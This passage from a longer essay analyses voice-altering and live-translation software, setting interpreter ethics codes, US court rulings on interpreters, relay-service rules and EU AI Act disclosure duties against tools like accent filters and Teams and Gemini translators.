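The rules for court interpreters are nearly as clear about tone. Indiana Courts want interpreters to use their voices to convey "the inflections, tone, and emotions of the speaker" without acting them out. Nevada lets the interpreter convey emotion in "a slightly diminished form". If a witness weeps, the interpreter shouldn't weep too, because that might look like mockery.

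The reasoning behind the Nevada rule depends on the judge and jury being able to see the witness weep, which limits how far a vendor could use the rule to defend tone softening. A call-centre worker can't see the caller, so when SoftVoice takes the distress out of his voice, she can detect it only from his words. NCIHC's *Supplements*, a working document for a revision of its code, recognises that interpreters on the phone also lack visual information. It asks interpreters to check that they have conveyed the meaning of all the nonverbal elements available to them.

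The rules are less clear about hesitation. Both states require interpreters to pass on rambling and incoherent statements, and Nevada also requires them to keep "every element of information". That presumably covers a witness's self-correction, such as "Monday, no, Tuesday", but neither state's accuracy rule mentions pauses or an "um". The *Supplements* tell interpreters to respect pauses and hesitations, but this is about letting people speak at their own pace and may not require the interpreter to reproduce them. A filter that tidied up hesitations would remove one of the better signs that a caller is frustrated.

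### Conduit or advocate?

Interpreters have long disagreed about whether they should act only as conduits. One argument for doing so is that the patient can't check what the doctor said, so if the interpreter improves it, she no longer knows what her doctor thinks. The interpreter may also have no medical training, and an explanation meant to help may be wrong. Acting only as a conduit also protects the patient's right to speak for herself in her own way, which interpreters call communicative autonomy. Garcia Beyaert (2015) presented it as a fundamental principle for community interpreters, and it also appears in NCIHC's *Core Values*, part of the draft revision. An interpreter who makes a patient's complaint more polite takes away some of that autonomy, even if the motive is kind.

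The case against limiting interpreters to relaying words is that two people can misunderstand each other even when every sentence is interpreted perfectly. Often the interpreter is the only person in the room who can tell. In an example from NCIHC, a doctor asks a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to swallow medicine, and the interpreter may point out the conflict. She may also intervene on a patient's behalf if everyone has overlooked his life-threatening allergy. Under another code, included in the American Translators Association handout *Comparing Codes of Ethics*, interpreters are expected to consider when to act as a "cultural clarifier".

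NCIHC uses the term "advocacy" for the strongest kind of intervention and accepts that it departs from impartiality. NCIHC's *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004) allows interpreters to advocate only after careful thought and only if less intrusive steps have failed.

The revision gives interpreters more room for judgment. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* explains that the profession was young when the first code appeared and that many interpreters now have decades of experience. It asks them to weigh the likely results of their choices and describes the new code as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed". NCIHC has collected comments on its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* but hasn't yet replaced the old documents.

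Even so, the revision doesn't let interpreters soften anything. NCIHC's *Accuracy and Completeness*, a working copy of the new accuracy rules, still has them repeat rude remarks and include the speaker's tone of voice. So the two camps disagree about when an interpreter may openly add something of her own, but neither wants her to secretly change someone else's message.

### A patient with two blood thinners

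One example in the *Supplements* concerns an interpreter who wonders whether a patient can safely take two blood thinners. Suppose the patient is a Spanish woman visiting an American clinic about an irregular heartbeat. The doctor asks what she takes, and she says "Sintrom", the brand name of a blood thinner sold in Spain but not in the United States. The interpreter knows what Sintrom is because his mother takes it, but he just repeats the name. The doctor doesn't recognise it, assumes it is a supplement, and prescribes a second blood thinner.

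A strict conduit would interpret the prescription and say nothing more. He has been perfectly accurate, and the patient might bleed to death.

He could instead slip a warning into his Spanish version, telling her to stop taking the Sintrom. She would think this was the doctor's advice. If he had misremembered what Sintrom was, or if the doctor was overlapping two blood thinners on purpose, as doctors sometimes do for a few days, she might stop a drug she needed and have a stroke.

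NCIHC recommends that the interpreter ask the doctor whether taking the two together is safe, and then tell the patient in her own language what the question was. The doctor makes the medical decision, and both doctor and patient know that the interpreter raised the question. If the interpreter's concern is mistaken, the exchange has taken only half a minute. NCIHC doesn't count this as advocacy, a term it reserves for stepping in to prevent imminent harm when nobody else is likely to. If the interpreter sees such a risk when a doctor is about to sedate a patient, for instance, he has to speak up while the patient is still awake.

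The advocates therefore seem right that an interpreter's silence can be indefensible, and the conduit camp is right that he shouldn't present his own opinion as the doctor's.

Another case in the *Supplements* is closer to tone softening. A surgeon was brusque to the point of rudeness, and the interpreter conveyed his tone. She eventually asked the patient whether she should say anything to the surgeon about it. The patient said no, because he wanted a skilled surgeon and didn't mind one without social skills. If the interpreter had softened the surgeon's tone, the patient would not have had that choice.

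### Whose words are they in court?

American courts have had to decide whether an interpreter's English sentence counts as the foreign speaker's own. Prosecutors can usually use a defendant's own statements against him, but statements by someone who doesn't come to court are harder to use. They may be hearsay, meaning second-hand statements offered as proof of what they assert, and the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them.

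In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a woman appealed against her conviction for conspiring to possess heroin and sell it. Fletcher, the judge who wrote the opinion, had to consider a federal drug officer's testimony about what Nazemian had said. The officer had understood her only through an interpreter, who didn't testify. The court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, allowed the testimony. If the interpreter was a mere "language conduit", the words were Nazemian's own, and she couldn't complain that she had been unable to confront herself. Judges should decide this case by case, using four factors:

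- who provided the interpreter
- any reason the interpreter might have had to distort what was said
- how well qualified the interpreter was, and how good at both languages
- whether people's later actions fitted the translation

The prosecution doesn't always win under this test. In 2000 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied the factors to a translated confession and found it unreliable. But Alarcon (1994), in *United States v. Garcia*, applied the test leniently, accepting translations that one of the conspirators made during a cocaine deal.

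Many courts reach the same result through agency. Xu (2014), in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence*, explains that the conduit theory lets a court infer that the interpreter was the defendant's agent. This agency is unusual because the police may have hired the interpreter, and the defendant may never have spoken to her before. The inference makes the defendant answerable for her words without requiring her to be loyal to him.

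In *United States v. Charles*, Barkett (2013) rejected the idea that a speaker and their interpreter are interchangeable. Manoucheka Charles, who spoke Haitian Creole, landed in Miami with an altered travel document, and an officer questioned her through an interpreter on the phone. The officer later told the jury that Charles had said she read the document on the plane and noticed it was "illegal" because it "didn't fit her profile". This was the only evidence that she knew about the alteration, and her lawyer had no chance to ask the interpreter which Creole words she had used.

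Writing for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Barkett reasoned that there were two sets of statements, Charles's in Creole and the interpreter's in English. The officer had understood only the English ones, so Charles had a right to cross-examine the interpreter. The *Nazemian* factors could show that an interpreter was reliable, but not that someone else had made the interpreter's statements. Charles still lost, because her lawyer hadn't objected on this ground at trial, and without an earlier ruling on the point the court couldn't call the mistake a plain error.

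Ross, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, gives an example of what cross-examination might reveal. A defendant confesses through an interpreter that he knew his car was "loaded", but he could have meant loaded with drugs or full of petrol.

Most later courts have followed *Nazemian*. In *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023), a judge in the District Court of the Virgin Islands noted that the Supreme Court hadn't settled the question, and she sided with the majority of courts. She thought little could go wrong in translating questions like where someone was born, but she wanted to hear more about the phone interpreter's skills and possible motives. The Ninth Circuit applied the four factors again in *United States v. Soriano* (2024), an unpublished decision that sets no precedent. The Eleventh Circuit has limited *Charles*. In 2022 it allowed translated transcripts of recorded calls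 without the translator's testimony, because the defence could cross-examine witnesses who vouched for the transcripts, including a man who had taken part in the calls.

Barkett has the better argument about who spoke. The majority rule is more practical, and it probably does no harm when the question is "Where were you born?" But a serious case is more likely to depend on a word like "illegal" or "loaded".

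When a witness testifies in court through an interpreter, the interpreter's version is the evidence. Under *Foreign Language Testimony*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, even jurors who speak the language must accept the interpreter's translation and disregard any other meaning. In Indiana, though, anyone who notices a mistake in the interpretation can raise it with the judge out of the jury's hearing, and the judge can take evidence and correct the record.

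### Relay operators

Telephone relay services let deaf people and people with speech disabilities use the phone. In the traditional version, a deaf caller types, and an operator reads the words aloud to the other person and types back the reply. In speech-to-speech relay, the operator listens to a caller whose speech is hard to understand and repeats the words clearly. Speech-to-speech relay is probably the closest human equivalent of accent conversion.

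The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, forbids relay operators to intentionally alter a conversation. They must relay everything verbatim unless the user specifically asks for a summary or asks for interpretation between English and American Sign Language. The rule has a narrow exception for laws against using the telephone for illegal purposes.

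The rule follows from the purpose of the service. When the FCC (2003) updated its relay rules, it noted that the law requires "functional equivalency", meaning that people with disabilities should get a phone service comparable to everyone else's. An operator who removed a deaf man's swearing would give him a worse service than a hearing caller, whose swearing goes through unchanged.

Speech-to-speech operators can help a little more actively, as long as the caller stays in control of the conversation and doesn't object. They can also remember details between calls if the caller asks. So the person who relies on the service decides when the operator may do more than repeat the caller's words. In accent conversion, the employer usually decides, even though the voice is the worker's.

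### How far these rules transfer to software

The most obvious difference is that people know an interpreter is there. Medical interpreters tell everyone at the start that they will interpret everything. If a phrase then sounds odd, the listener can suspect the translation before suspecting the speaker. A customer who has never heard of accent conversion can't do this. But a company could announce its filter at the start of a call, as an interpreter announces herself.

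It is harder to give software the interpreter's power to interrupt. An interpreter who isn't sure whether she heard "vest" or "west" can stop and ask, but an accent converter has a fraction of a second to produce one or the other. It could let the original sound through whenever its confidence was low, to avoid replacing the worker's word with a wrong one. The customer would then hear the worker's accent change in the middle of a sentence, which vendors would probably hate. A program that only adjusts sound also can't detect that two people have misunderstood each other, as the interpreter did with the Sintrom. Errors in machine translation raise the same problem on a larger scale.

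Nobody can cross-examine a filter, but if its operator keeps the original sound and the exact version of the program, an expert could run the call again and compare the original with the edited version. Charles's lawyer, by contrast, had only an officer's account of an interpreter's English. Keeping recordings does raise a privacy concern. The FCC generally bars relay operators from keeping any record of a conversation after the call, whereas SoftVoice already records calls.

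As a simpler check, the officers in *Soriano* had the interpreters read the suspect's statement back to her line by line, with deliberate mistakes to see whether she would notice. She corrected them all. This worked because she could hear what the officers were about to attribute to her. A caller never hears the softened version of his own voice, so he can't correct it.

SoftVoice wouldn't do well on the *Nazemian* factors. The employer supplies it and has a motive to prefer calm callers, and the only published tests come from the seller. That hardly matters when a dispute is about words, which SoftVoice doesn't change. It would matter if a caller said "I know where your office is" and a worker had to testify about whether the caller sounded threatening. But all these cases involve human interpreters, and a court might treat a voice filter more like a bad phone line.

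Software is better than people in some ways. Indiana recommends two interpreters, where practical, for more than two hours of continuous simultaneous work, because people get tired and make mistakes. Using a filter avoids the risk of fatigue, and of a person taking offence at the conversation or gossiping about it afterwards.

The codes are least helpful when the message itself harms the listener. They preserve what the speaker wants to convey and leave the listener to cope with it. That is reasonable for a patient with one rude surgeon, but less so for a worker who takes abusive calls all day. Interpreters have a similar problem because they have to hear distressing things and repeat them. NCIHC recognises that this can traumatise them. It recommends debriefing, counselling and finding someone to take over when an interpreter can't continue, but doesn't suggest making the message milder.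 Call centres could offer their workers the same help.

The relay rule would more or less abolish SoftVoice if it were applied unchanged to call centres, because only the caller could ask for softening, and the man screaming about a refund he has already received won't ask. That seems too strict for calls like his. The interpreters' rule about openness would be easier to adopt. It would let the worker hear a softer voice as long as both she and the caller knew the software was changing the caller's voice.

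## Live machine translation on phones, earbuds and video calls

Live translation software interprets for people who don't have a human interpreter. It changes more than other conversation filters do, because it replaces all of the speaker's words. It may also be the only way two people can talk, so it can leave both of them better off even if it makes many mistakes.

### Two ways to translate speech

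Some systems, such as the Interpreter tool in Microsoft's Teams meeting software, translate in a chain of steps. According to Microsoft, a speech recogniser turns what someone says into English text, a translation program turns the English into the listener's language, and a synthetic voice reads out the result. On that description, a Japanese speaker's words pass through English even when the listener is Korean.

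Each step can lose something that the later steps can't recover. The stress in "I didn't say *she* broke it" implies that somebody else did, but the recogniser writes down words and can drop the stress. If it misses a quiet "might" in "I might fix it on Friday", even an accurate translation of the transcript will be a promise to fix it.

Translating Japanese into Korean through English can also lose politeness. Japanese and Korean verbs show how formal a speaker is being, but English verbs mostly don't, so the software has to guess how formal the Korean should be. Gender can disappear in the same way. If a Spanish woman mentions *mi amiga*, a female friend, the English "my friend" drops the gender. If the software picks the masculine *mein Freund* in German, her listener will probably think she has a boyfriend. Microsoft warns that Interpreter may get names, genders and technical terms wrong.

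The other design uses a single model that turns speech into translated speech. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes one such model, released in June 2026. It translates continuously while the person is still talking, and Google says it preserves their intonation, pace and pitch. Because it works from the sound itself, it can in principle carry over a stressed word or a shaky voice.

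Live translation can still lose track of who is speaking. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the translated voice may shift after a long pause, or get stuck on one voice when several people talk in quick succession. If a family is talking to a doctor, the daughter's question might come out in her father's voice. The model can also have difficulty detecting the language when someone speaks with a non-native accent, so an immigrant who tries to speak the other person's language may get worse results than one who uses their own.

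This design also risks losing a speaker's hedging. Google promises both smooth speech without awkward pauses and the speaker's own pacing. Those aims conflict when somebody hesitates for two seconds before saying "I suppose so", because the pause conveys much of what they meant.

The chain's one clear advantage is that it leaves text between the steps. An engineer can read the English and see whether the recogniser or the translator made the mistake. A single model can also produce transcripts, which Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, describes as optional, but they may show what went wrong without showing why.

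### Why translating sooner costs accuracy

Suppose a German speaker says, "Ich nehme Ihr Angebot nicht an", meaning "I do not accept your offer". The first four words could also begin an acceptance, and "nicht", which reverses the meaning, comes second to last. Software that starts translating after "Angebot" has to predict the rest, and if it says "I accept your offer", it then has to correct the mistake. Captions can be corrected on the screen, but a listener has already heard the spoken words and may have started to reply.

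Waiting solves this problem. According to Android Authority, Google's Pixel phones wait for a pause before they translate a call. Teams has a "consecutive" mode that waits until the speaker has finished, which Microsoft recommends for negotiations and customer meetings. The advice is sensible, but this mode makes the conversation much longer because everyone hears each turn twice.

Google's own tests give some idea of how long listeners wait when the software doesn't. On 2 December 2026 Google began moving its Translate app and its video-meeting service, Meet, to a newer model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, as McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reported. The company compared it with the previous model on 1,500 pieces of speech in 12 language pairs, including English to Hindi and German to English. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports two measures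 of delay. One is the time from when the speaker starts until the first translated sound. The other matches each word with its translation:

word lag = time when the translated word begins − time when the original word ended

| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| First translated sound | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Average word lag | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |
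| Translation quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The new model starts speaking sooner, but its words arrive later on average, and its translations are better. This is consistent with the idea that waiting for more context helps, but doesn't prove it, because the two models probably differ in other ways and the new one might have scored higher even with the same lag. Google reports particular improvement for languages with very different word orders, such as English and Hindi, where waiting should help most.

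The quality score comes from an automated count of translation errors, and GeekRadar points out that 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the words were right. An average like this also doesn't show how often the mistakes matter. A slightly odd word for "kitchen" and a missing "not" in "I do not accept" are both errors, but only the second could lose somebody a flat. A test for negotiations would need to count lost negatives, conditions and hedges separately. A test for politeness would need listeners who know both languages to judge whether the translation sounded as respectful as the original.

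Even the fastest of these times is far above the 400-millisecond limit that the ITU recommends to telephone planners. People can cope with the delay if they know why they are waiting. Teams shows an indicator when somebody is still listening to a translation, and Google's *Learn about Speech Translation* tells Meet users to wait until a symbol disappears before responding. Someone who doesn't know that the other person is using translation has no such explanation for the silence.

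### Who turns it on, and what the other person is told

The answer varies even among Apple's products. With AirPods, Apple's earbuds, the wearer starts the translation and hears the other person's words in the wearer's own language. Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* doesn't describe any alert to the other person. The wearer then answers aloud and can show a written translation on an iPhone or play it through the phone's speaker, at which point the other person will probably realize that software is involved. But a wearer who understands the language better than they speak it, or who only wants to listen, needn't show anything.

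Starting translation on an ordinary phone call alerts both people, according to Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone*. The other person hears a spoken translation. FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, shows translated captions instead, and AppleInsider notes that it leaves the speaker's voice unchanged. Apple's Messages app is the most open of the three because it sends the original with the translation, so a recipient who doubts a sentence can show both versions to someone bilingual.

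Google's products also vary. On a Pixel phone, Voice Translate is off until the owner turns it on. According to Google's *Use Voice Translate*, each person hears a short announcement in their own language before the conversation begins. This is similar to how a human interpreter would introduce herself, and people benefit from it without having to read a help page. The Translate app has a listening mode for Android phones that plays the translation through the earpiece, which Google recommends for people who want to hear translations "without others hearing". This is considerate on a guided tour, but in a negotiation it could let one side follow a private discussion that the other side thought was safe.

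Since October 2026, each participant in Meet has been able to turn on translation independently, in any combination of 63 languages. Speakers decide whether the software may translate them for others, and can change their minds at any time (Google, 2026). Few of the filters so far have given the speaker such a veto. It may be hard to use, because refusing translation in a meeting with foreign clients more or less means refusing to talk to them.

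In the simultaneous mode of Teams, the listener turns on Interpreter. Microsoft says an indicator appears on the speaker's video, and people who aren't using Interpreter can also see that someone's speech is being translated. According to Microsoft's June 2026 notice, *Interpreter simultaneous mode enhancements*, a "shimmer" effect will now appear only to people who have turned on the tool, because it distracted the others. That seems harmless as long as the plainer indicator stays.

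In January 2026, Topedia's *Interpreter Agent is now available in Teams Calls* (2026) reported that Interpreter notified the other party on calls between Teams users, but not on calls to ordinary phone numbers. Microsoft's current instructions say that Interpreter doesn't support calls to ordinary numbers, which removes the problem. But the people who weren't notified didn't have the software, and they were probably the least likely to guess that Interpreter was in use.

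| Product | Who turns it on | What tells the other person | Voice of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirPods, in person | The wearer | Nothing automatic in Apple's instructions | Apple's instructions don't mention imitation |
| iPhone call | The person who taps "Start Translation" | An alert to both people | Apple's instructions don't mention imitation |
| Pixel call | The phone's owner | A spoken announcement to both people | Imitates the speaker |
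| Google Meet | Each listener, if the speaker allows it | A setting that lets speakers refuse | Similar to the speaker's |
| Teams, simultaneous mode | Each listener with a licence | An indicator on the speaker's video | Imitates the speaker by default |

Who can understand whom depends partly on who has paid. In a Meet call between two people, both can use translation if either has a paid plan. In Teams' simultaneous mode, only people with a licence can hear translations, and anonymous participants and guests can't use the feature. A company with licences could therefore hear a foreign supplier in translation while the supplier struggles with the company's English. Teams avoids this in consecutive mode, where everybody hears the translation. AirPods can create a similar imbalance. SoundGuys describes their translation feature as one-sided when only one person has them, since the wearer hears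 the translation and the other person reads it on the wearer's phone.

### Borrowed voices

An imitated voice helps listeners follow who is talking, and it may be more pleasant than one synthetic voice for everyone. Google says it makes people on Pixel calls feel connected. Teams samples short stretches of speech to copy the speaker's tone and style. Microsoft says it does so without storing the samples or exaggerating emotions.

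Translating speech in the speaker's own voice also makes mistakes more convincing. If a translation wrongly says that your landlord will lower the rent, you are more likely to believe he promised this when you hear it in his voice than in a flat, robotic one, which may remind you that a machine chose the words. Human interpreters use their own voices, which reminds listeners that someone is relaying the speaker's words.

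Microsoft has also become less strict about asking users before imitating their voices. Before Interpreter came out, a spokesperson said it could imitate people's voices only with their consent, given through a notification or a setting, according to UC Today's *Microsoft Teams Users Can Soon Use Voice Cloning Technology*. Microsoft's *Manage Interpreter agent for your organization* now describes imitation as the default for licensed users who turn on Interpreter, and strongly recommends that administrators keep that default. Users can still choose an automated voice, but many won't look for the setting.

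Google watermarks all the audio that its translation model generates, so that software can later identify it as artificial. This could help if someone passed off a translated recording as the original. The watermark is inaudible, so it doesn't help the listener during the conversation, and it doesn't show whether the translation was right.

### Swearing in another language

Some translation software also masks profanity. DeepL, a German translation company, replaces it with asterisks in the transcripts and captions of its Voice product, in both the original language and the translation. Like Roblox's old hash marks, the asterisks show the reader that something is missing. DeepL says it masks only text. The software sometimes masks neighbouring words as well, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. It can also mistranscribe a person's name as something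 offensive and mask that.

Microsoft's *Profanity filter is disabled by default for captions* (2026) announces that Teams captions will show swear words by default, to improve accessibility and meet EU requirements. The reasoning resembles the American rule for relay operators, in that deaf people who depend on captions should be able to read what everyone else can hear. But the speech recogniser that Microsoft sells to developers still masks profanity by default, and Microsoft's instructions for Interpreter don't specify whether swear words are kept in the translation that listeners hear.

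Even software designed to translate every insult may get the strength wrong. Microsoft says that its text translator usually keeps profanity, but that the result can be stronger or weaker than the original because cultures differ about what is offensive. In Quebec, *tabarnak* is a serious swear word that comes from the word for a church tabernacle. An English listener who heard a literal translation would hear a religious reference instead of swearing. SoftBank set out to make callers sound calmer, whereas a translator can make a speaker sound calmer or angrier by accident, without serving anyone in particular.

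### A tenant, a landlord and a missing "if"

Suppose a woman who speaks Spanish is looking at a flat, and the landlord speaks only English. Her earbuds translate what he says, and her phone translates her replies. As a bus goes past, he says, "I'd take a hundred dollars off the rent if you signed for two years."

The software misses the end of the sentence and turns "I'd" into "I'll". She hears, in Spanish, "I'll take a hundred dollars off the rent." She says this suits her very well, and the phone translates her answer correctly. The landlord thinks she has agreed to stay for two years, and they shake hands, both pleased.

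Neither of them has reason to suspect a mistake, because her answer makes sense as a reply to both his original sentence and the mistranslation. The accurate translation of her answer has therefore hidden the earlier error.

She has a small chance of noticing. Boostlingo, which sells interpreting services and so has an interest in finding fault, tested AirPods and complained that the wearer hears the speaker and the translation at the same time. The overlap is distracting, but it might let her catch the words "two years" if she knows a little English. Noise cancellation makes this less likely because, as MacRumors explains, it turns down the other speaker's real voice. The landlord has no chance of noticing, because he never hears the Spanish version of his offer. He can only check the English version of her answer against common sense.

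Who loses depends on when they find out. If he produces a written lease for two years, she may refuse to sign, having already turned down another flat. If they rely on the handshake, she may move out after a year, and he loses the second year's rent that he gave up a hundred dollars a month to secure. Either way, each will think the other has broken a promise. The vendor is likely to lose least. Apple warns users that translations may be inaccurate and tells them to check important information. The tenant is the user, but she can't check without finding someone who speaks both languages, and the landlord hasn't seen the warning.

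The delay could hurt him too. After he names a price, she says nothing for several seconds because she is waiting for the Spanish translation. If he doesn't know about the earbuds, he may take her silence for reluctance and offer another fifty dollars off, even though she didn't intend the delay as a tactic.

The tenant chose the software and uses it for her own purposes, so she is its principal and the landlord is a non-principal. The software doesn't have to get him a good rent. If her microphone picks her up muttering to a friend that she would happily pay the full price, the software shouldn't tell him, because it would be strange for her agent to ruin her negotiating position.

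But her software does speak for him in one respect, because it tells her what he has offered. Anyone who relays an offer has to report it correctly, even when working only for the person receiving it. So the software owed him an accurate translation of his sentence and some sign that she was relying on a translation. Knowing that, he could have used shorter sentences or asked her to repeat the terms. This is easy to require of her software because she needs it too, as the one who may end up without a flat.

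The two duties would conflict if her software did more than translate. It might turn her "I was hoping for a bit less" into "I won't pay more than nine hundred". She might be delighted with the result, and people hire agents for this kind of help. But he would mistake the software's negotiating strategy for her own words, and she might not know that she had given him an ultimatum.

Showing the landlord an English translation of what the tenant heard would have let him catch the missing "if". He would have seen "I'll take a hundred dollars off the rent", noticed that the two-year condition was missing, and corrected it. Apple's instructions describe showing him her words in his language, but not a back-translation of his own. Back-translation isn't a perfect check, because the second translation can introduce a new error or happen to repair the first one. It would be tedious for every remark,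 but worth the few seconds for prices, dates and conditions.

### Compared with what?

The man who shouts at a call-centre worker about his bill shares a language with her, so they could still talk without SoftVoice, and we can ask whether that conversation would have been better. Without translation, the tenant and the landlord might have tried to discuss the radiators by pointing and then given up.

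This lowers the standard translation must meet to be useful. Grab, a taxi-booking app company, is testing Google's model on calls between drivers and travellers, who make over 10 million voice calls a month through the app. If the software translates the driver's "beside the hotel" as "behind the hotel", the traveller walks around the building. Without the software, they might not have found each other at all. An error rate that would make an accent converter useless could be tolerable here.

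But without the software, people may still have someone to interpret for them. The tenant might have brought a bilingual cousin, and a hospital might have provided an interpreter. A hospital that stops booking interpreters because it has bought an app can't take credit for the app being better than nothing, because its patients have lost whatever a professional would have done better. The woman taking Sintrom needed an interpreter willing to speak up, and even a perfect translation wouldn't have protected her.

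Users also have unusual difficulty telling whether a translation has worked. A customer who hears a converted accent can tell when the words turn into nonsense, because they are supposed to be in his language. With translation, neither person can compare what the speaker meant with what the listener heard. Google advises Meet users to rephrase a message if they suspect a translation problem, but the speaker, who would have to rephrase it, usually won't suspect one until the reply makes no sense.

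The obvious ways to check a translation have limits. Captions in Meet match the translated audio, so they are easy to follow but repeat its mistakes. The volume slider in Teams lets the listener hear more of the original speech, but this helps only those who understand some of it.

A bilingual person could compare the two versions afterwards, but most of the products don't keep both. Teams recordings include the original speech but not the translation, and the translated transcript is available only during the meeting. Meet recordings don't include the translation either. A Pixel phone keeps no audio or transcript of a translated call. This protects privacy, and most people ordering dinner abroad would prefer it. But if the tenant and the landlord had made their deal on such a call, neither could have shown what she was told. Running the original through the software again might not reproduce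 the translation, because the vendor may have replaced the model since then, as Google did in December.

### The American rule on human review

American health-care law deals with this problem by requiring a person to check certain machine translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. As issued in 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services' rule under that section requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source material contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions and consent forms would clearly qualify.

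It's less clear how far this applies to live speech. The rule defines machine translation as text-based, though it allows for optional audio input or output. A system like the one in Teams seems to fit that definition, since it turns speech into text, translates the text, and reads the result aloud in a synthetic voice. A single model that translates speech directly into speech fits less well. It would be odd if a hospital's duties depended on which design its app used, since the patient hears a translated voice either way.

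Human review also isn't practical in a live conversation. A translator can correct a leaflet before the patient reads it, but a translator who had to approve each of a doctor's sentences before the patient heard it could simply interpret instead. If the translator checked the conversation the next day, the patient might already have taken the wrong dose.

For speech, the more useful part of the rule is a separate requirement that hospitals offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one for meaningful access to care. An app could still help a patient find the right clinic or ask for a blanket while the interpreter is on the way. The risk is that the conversation moves on to something like chest pain and nobody switches from the app to the interpreter.

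## What the law requires people to be told

The American rule on human review concerns whether a translation is right, while disclosure laws concern whether people know that software is involved. Lawmakers mostly wrote disclosure laws for systems that take the place of a human speaker, such as chatbots and robocalls. When a worker in Manila talks through an accent filter, the customer is still speaking to a person, so a law requiring companies to disclose that they use a robot may not apply. Even a law that covers her altered voice may protect only one of the two people on the call.

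### Which European duties apply now

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 50 contains most of its duties to tell people about AI, and Article 5 bans some uses. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed some of the dates.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| No inferring workers' emotions | Vendor and deployer | 2 February 2025 |
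| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Vendor | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content so that software can detect it | Vendor | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Tell people that emotion recognition is running | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Extra safeguards for emotion recognition as a high-risk use | Vendor and deployer | 2 December 2027 |

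So all the duties to inform people are now in force, and the Omnibus mainly postponed the heavier rules on testing, documentation and oversight.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI covers systems meant to interact directly with people. A customer on a filtered call interacts with the worker, and the software only changes how the worker sounds. This duty was written for chatbots and probably doesn't cover accent filters, tone filters or translators.

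The marking duty is a better fit. It covers systems that generate synthetic audio, and an accent converter like PHONOS generates new sound from scratch. But the Act exempts software that helps with standard editing, or that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Noise cancelling should easily qualify. A vendor of accent software could argue that the words stay the same, but the exemption refers to the input as well as its meaning, and clients buy the software to change the sound substantially. A tone filter that softens shouting has a stronger claim to be standard editing, but the claim gets weaker the better the filter works. A translator replaces every sound the speaker made, which is hard to call a minor alteration even if the meaning stays the same.

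The outcome of this argument makes little difference to the people on the call. The mark only has to be readable by software, as Google's watermark is, so the customer wouldn't notice it.

### Is a converted accent a deepfake?

The deepfake duty would require a notice that people could hear or read. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. Read literally, this definition seems to include a worker's converted voice as well as a politician's faked speech, because the converted voice resembles an existing person, the worker, and the customer takes it for her natural voice. On that reading, her employer would have to disclose the change.

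The employer could reply that nothing important is false, because the worker really is on the line and said those words. That is reasonable for noise cancelling but less convincing for accent conversion, because the customer is meant to believe the accent is real.

For tone softening, the deepfake duty protects the wrong person. It exists so that people who receive manipulated content aren't fooled by it. When software calms a shouting customer's voice, the worker receives the altered version and probably already knows about the filter. The duty doesn't protect the customer, whose voice the software changed.

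A listener who has turned on translation software knows that the voice is artificial, even if it imitates the speaker. The Act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the tenant with the translating earbuds would owe the landlord no disclosure under this rule. If the landlord used the earbuds for his business, the duty could apply to him.

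### When software listens for anger

The rule on emotion recognition is more useful to the customer, because it requires a deployer to tell the people exposed to such a system that it is operating. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice, to identify or infer someone's emotions or intentions. SoftBank described its 2024 prototype as using "emotion recognition", so a company that used a similar product on European callers would apparently have to tell them.

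A vendor might be able to avoid this. The Act's introductory text says that detecting an obvious feature, such as a raised voice or a whisper, isn't emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. The vendor could say that its filter detects and lowers loud, piercing sounds without inferring how the caller feels. That would be plausible if the filter treated an excited caller and a furious one alike, but a filter that softened only the furious one would have to tell them apart somehow.

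Even where the duty applies, the notice might not help. The company has to say that emotion recognition is operating, but not that the worker will hear a calmer voice. The woman whose father's oxygen machine has failed could listen to the whole notice and still not realise she needs to put her urgency into words.

The Act is much stricter about workers. It bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission uses call centres as an example. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. But the ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' emotions, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers, which is close to what SoftVoice does.

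A European employer could therefore use software to soften angry customers' voices, as long as it told them about any emotion recognition, but it couldn't use the same software to detect irritation in a worker's voice and make her sound warmer. The ban doesn't cover an accent filter that changes pronunciation without assessing anyone's mood. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

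### A bill that may treat a filtered worker as a machine

The American proposals come from politicians who want call-centre jobs back in the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (S. 2495) would require each worker who deals with an American consumer to state her physical location at the start of the conversation. If she is abroad, she would also have to say that the customer can ask for an immediate transfer to someone in the United States. The rule wouldn't apply if everyone taking part for the company is in the United States, or if the customer knowingly called a foreign business.

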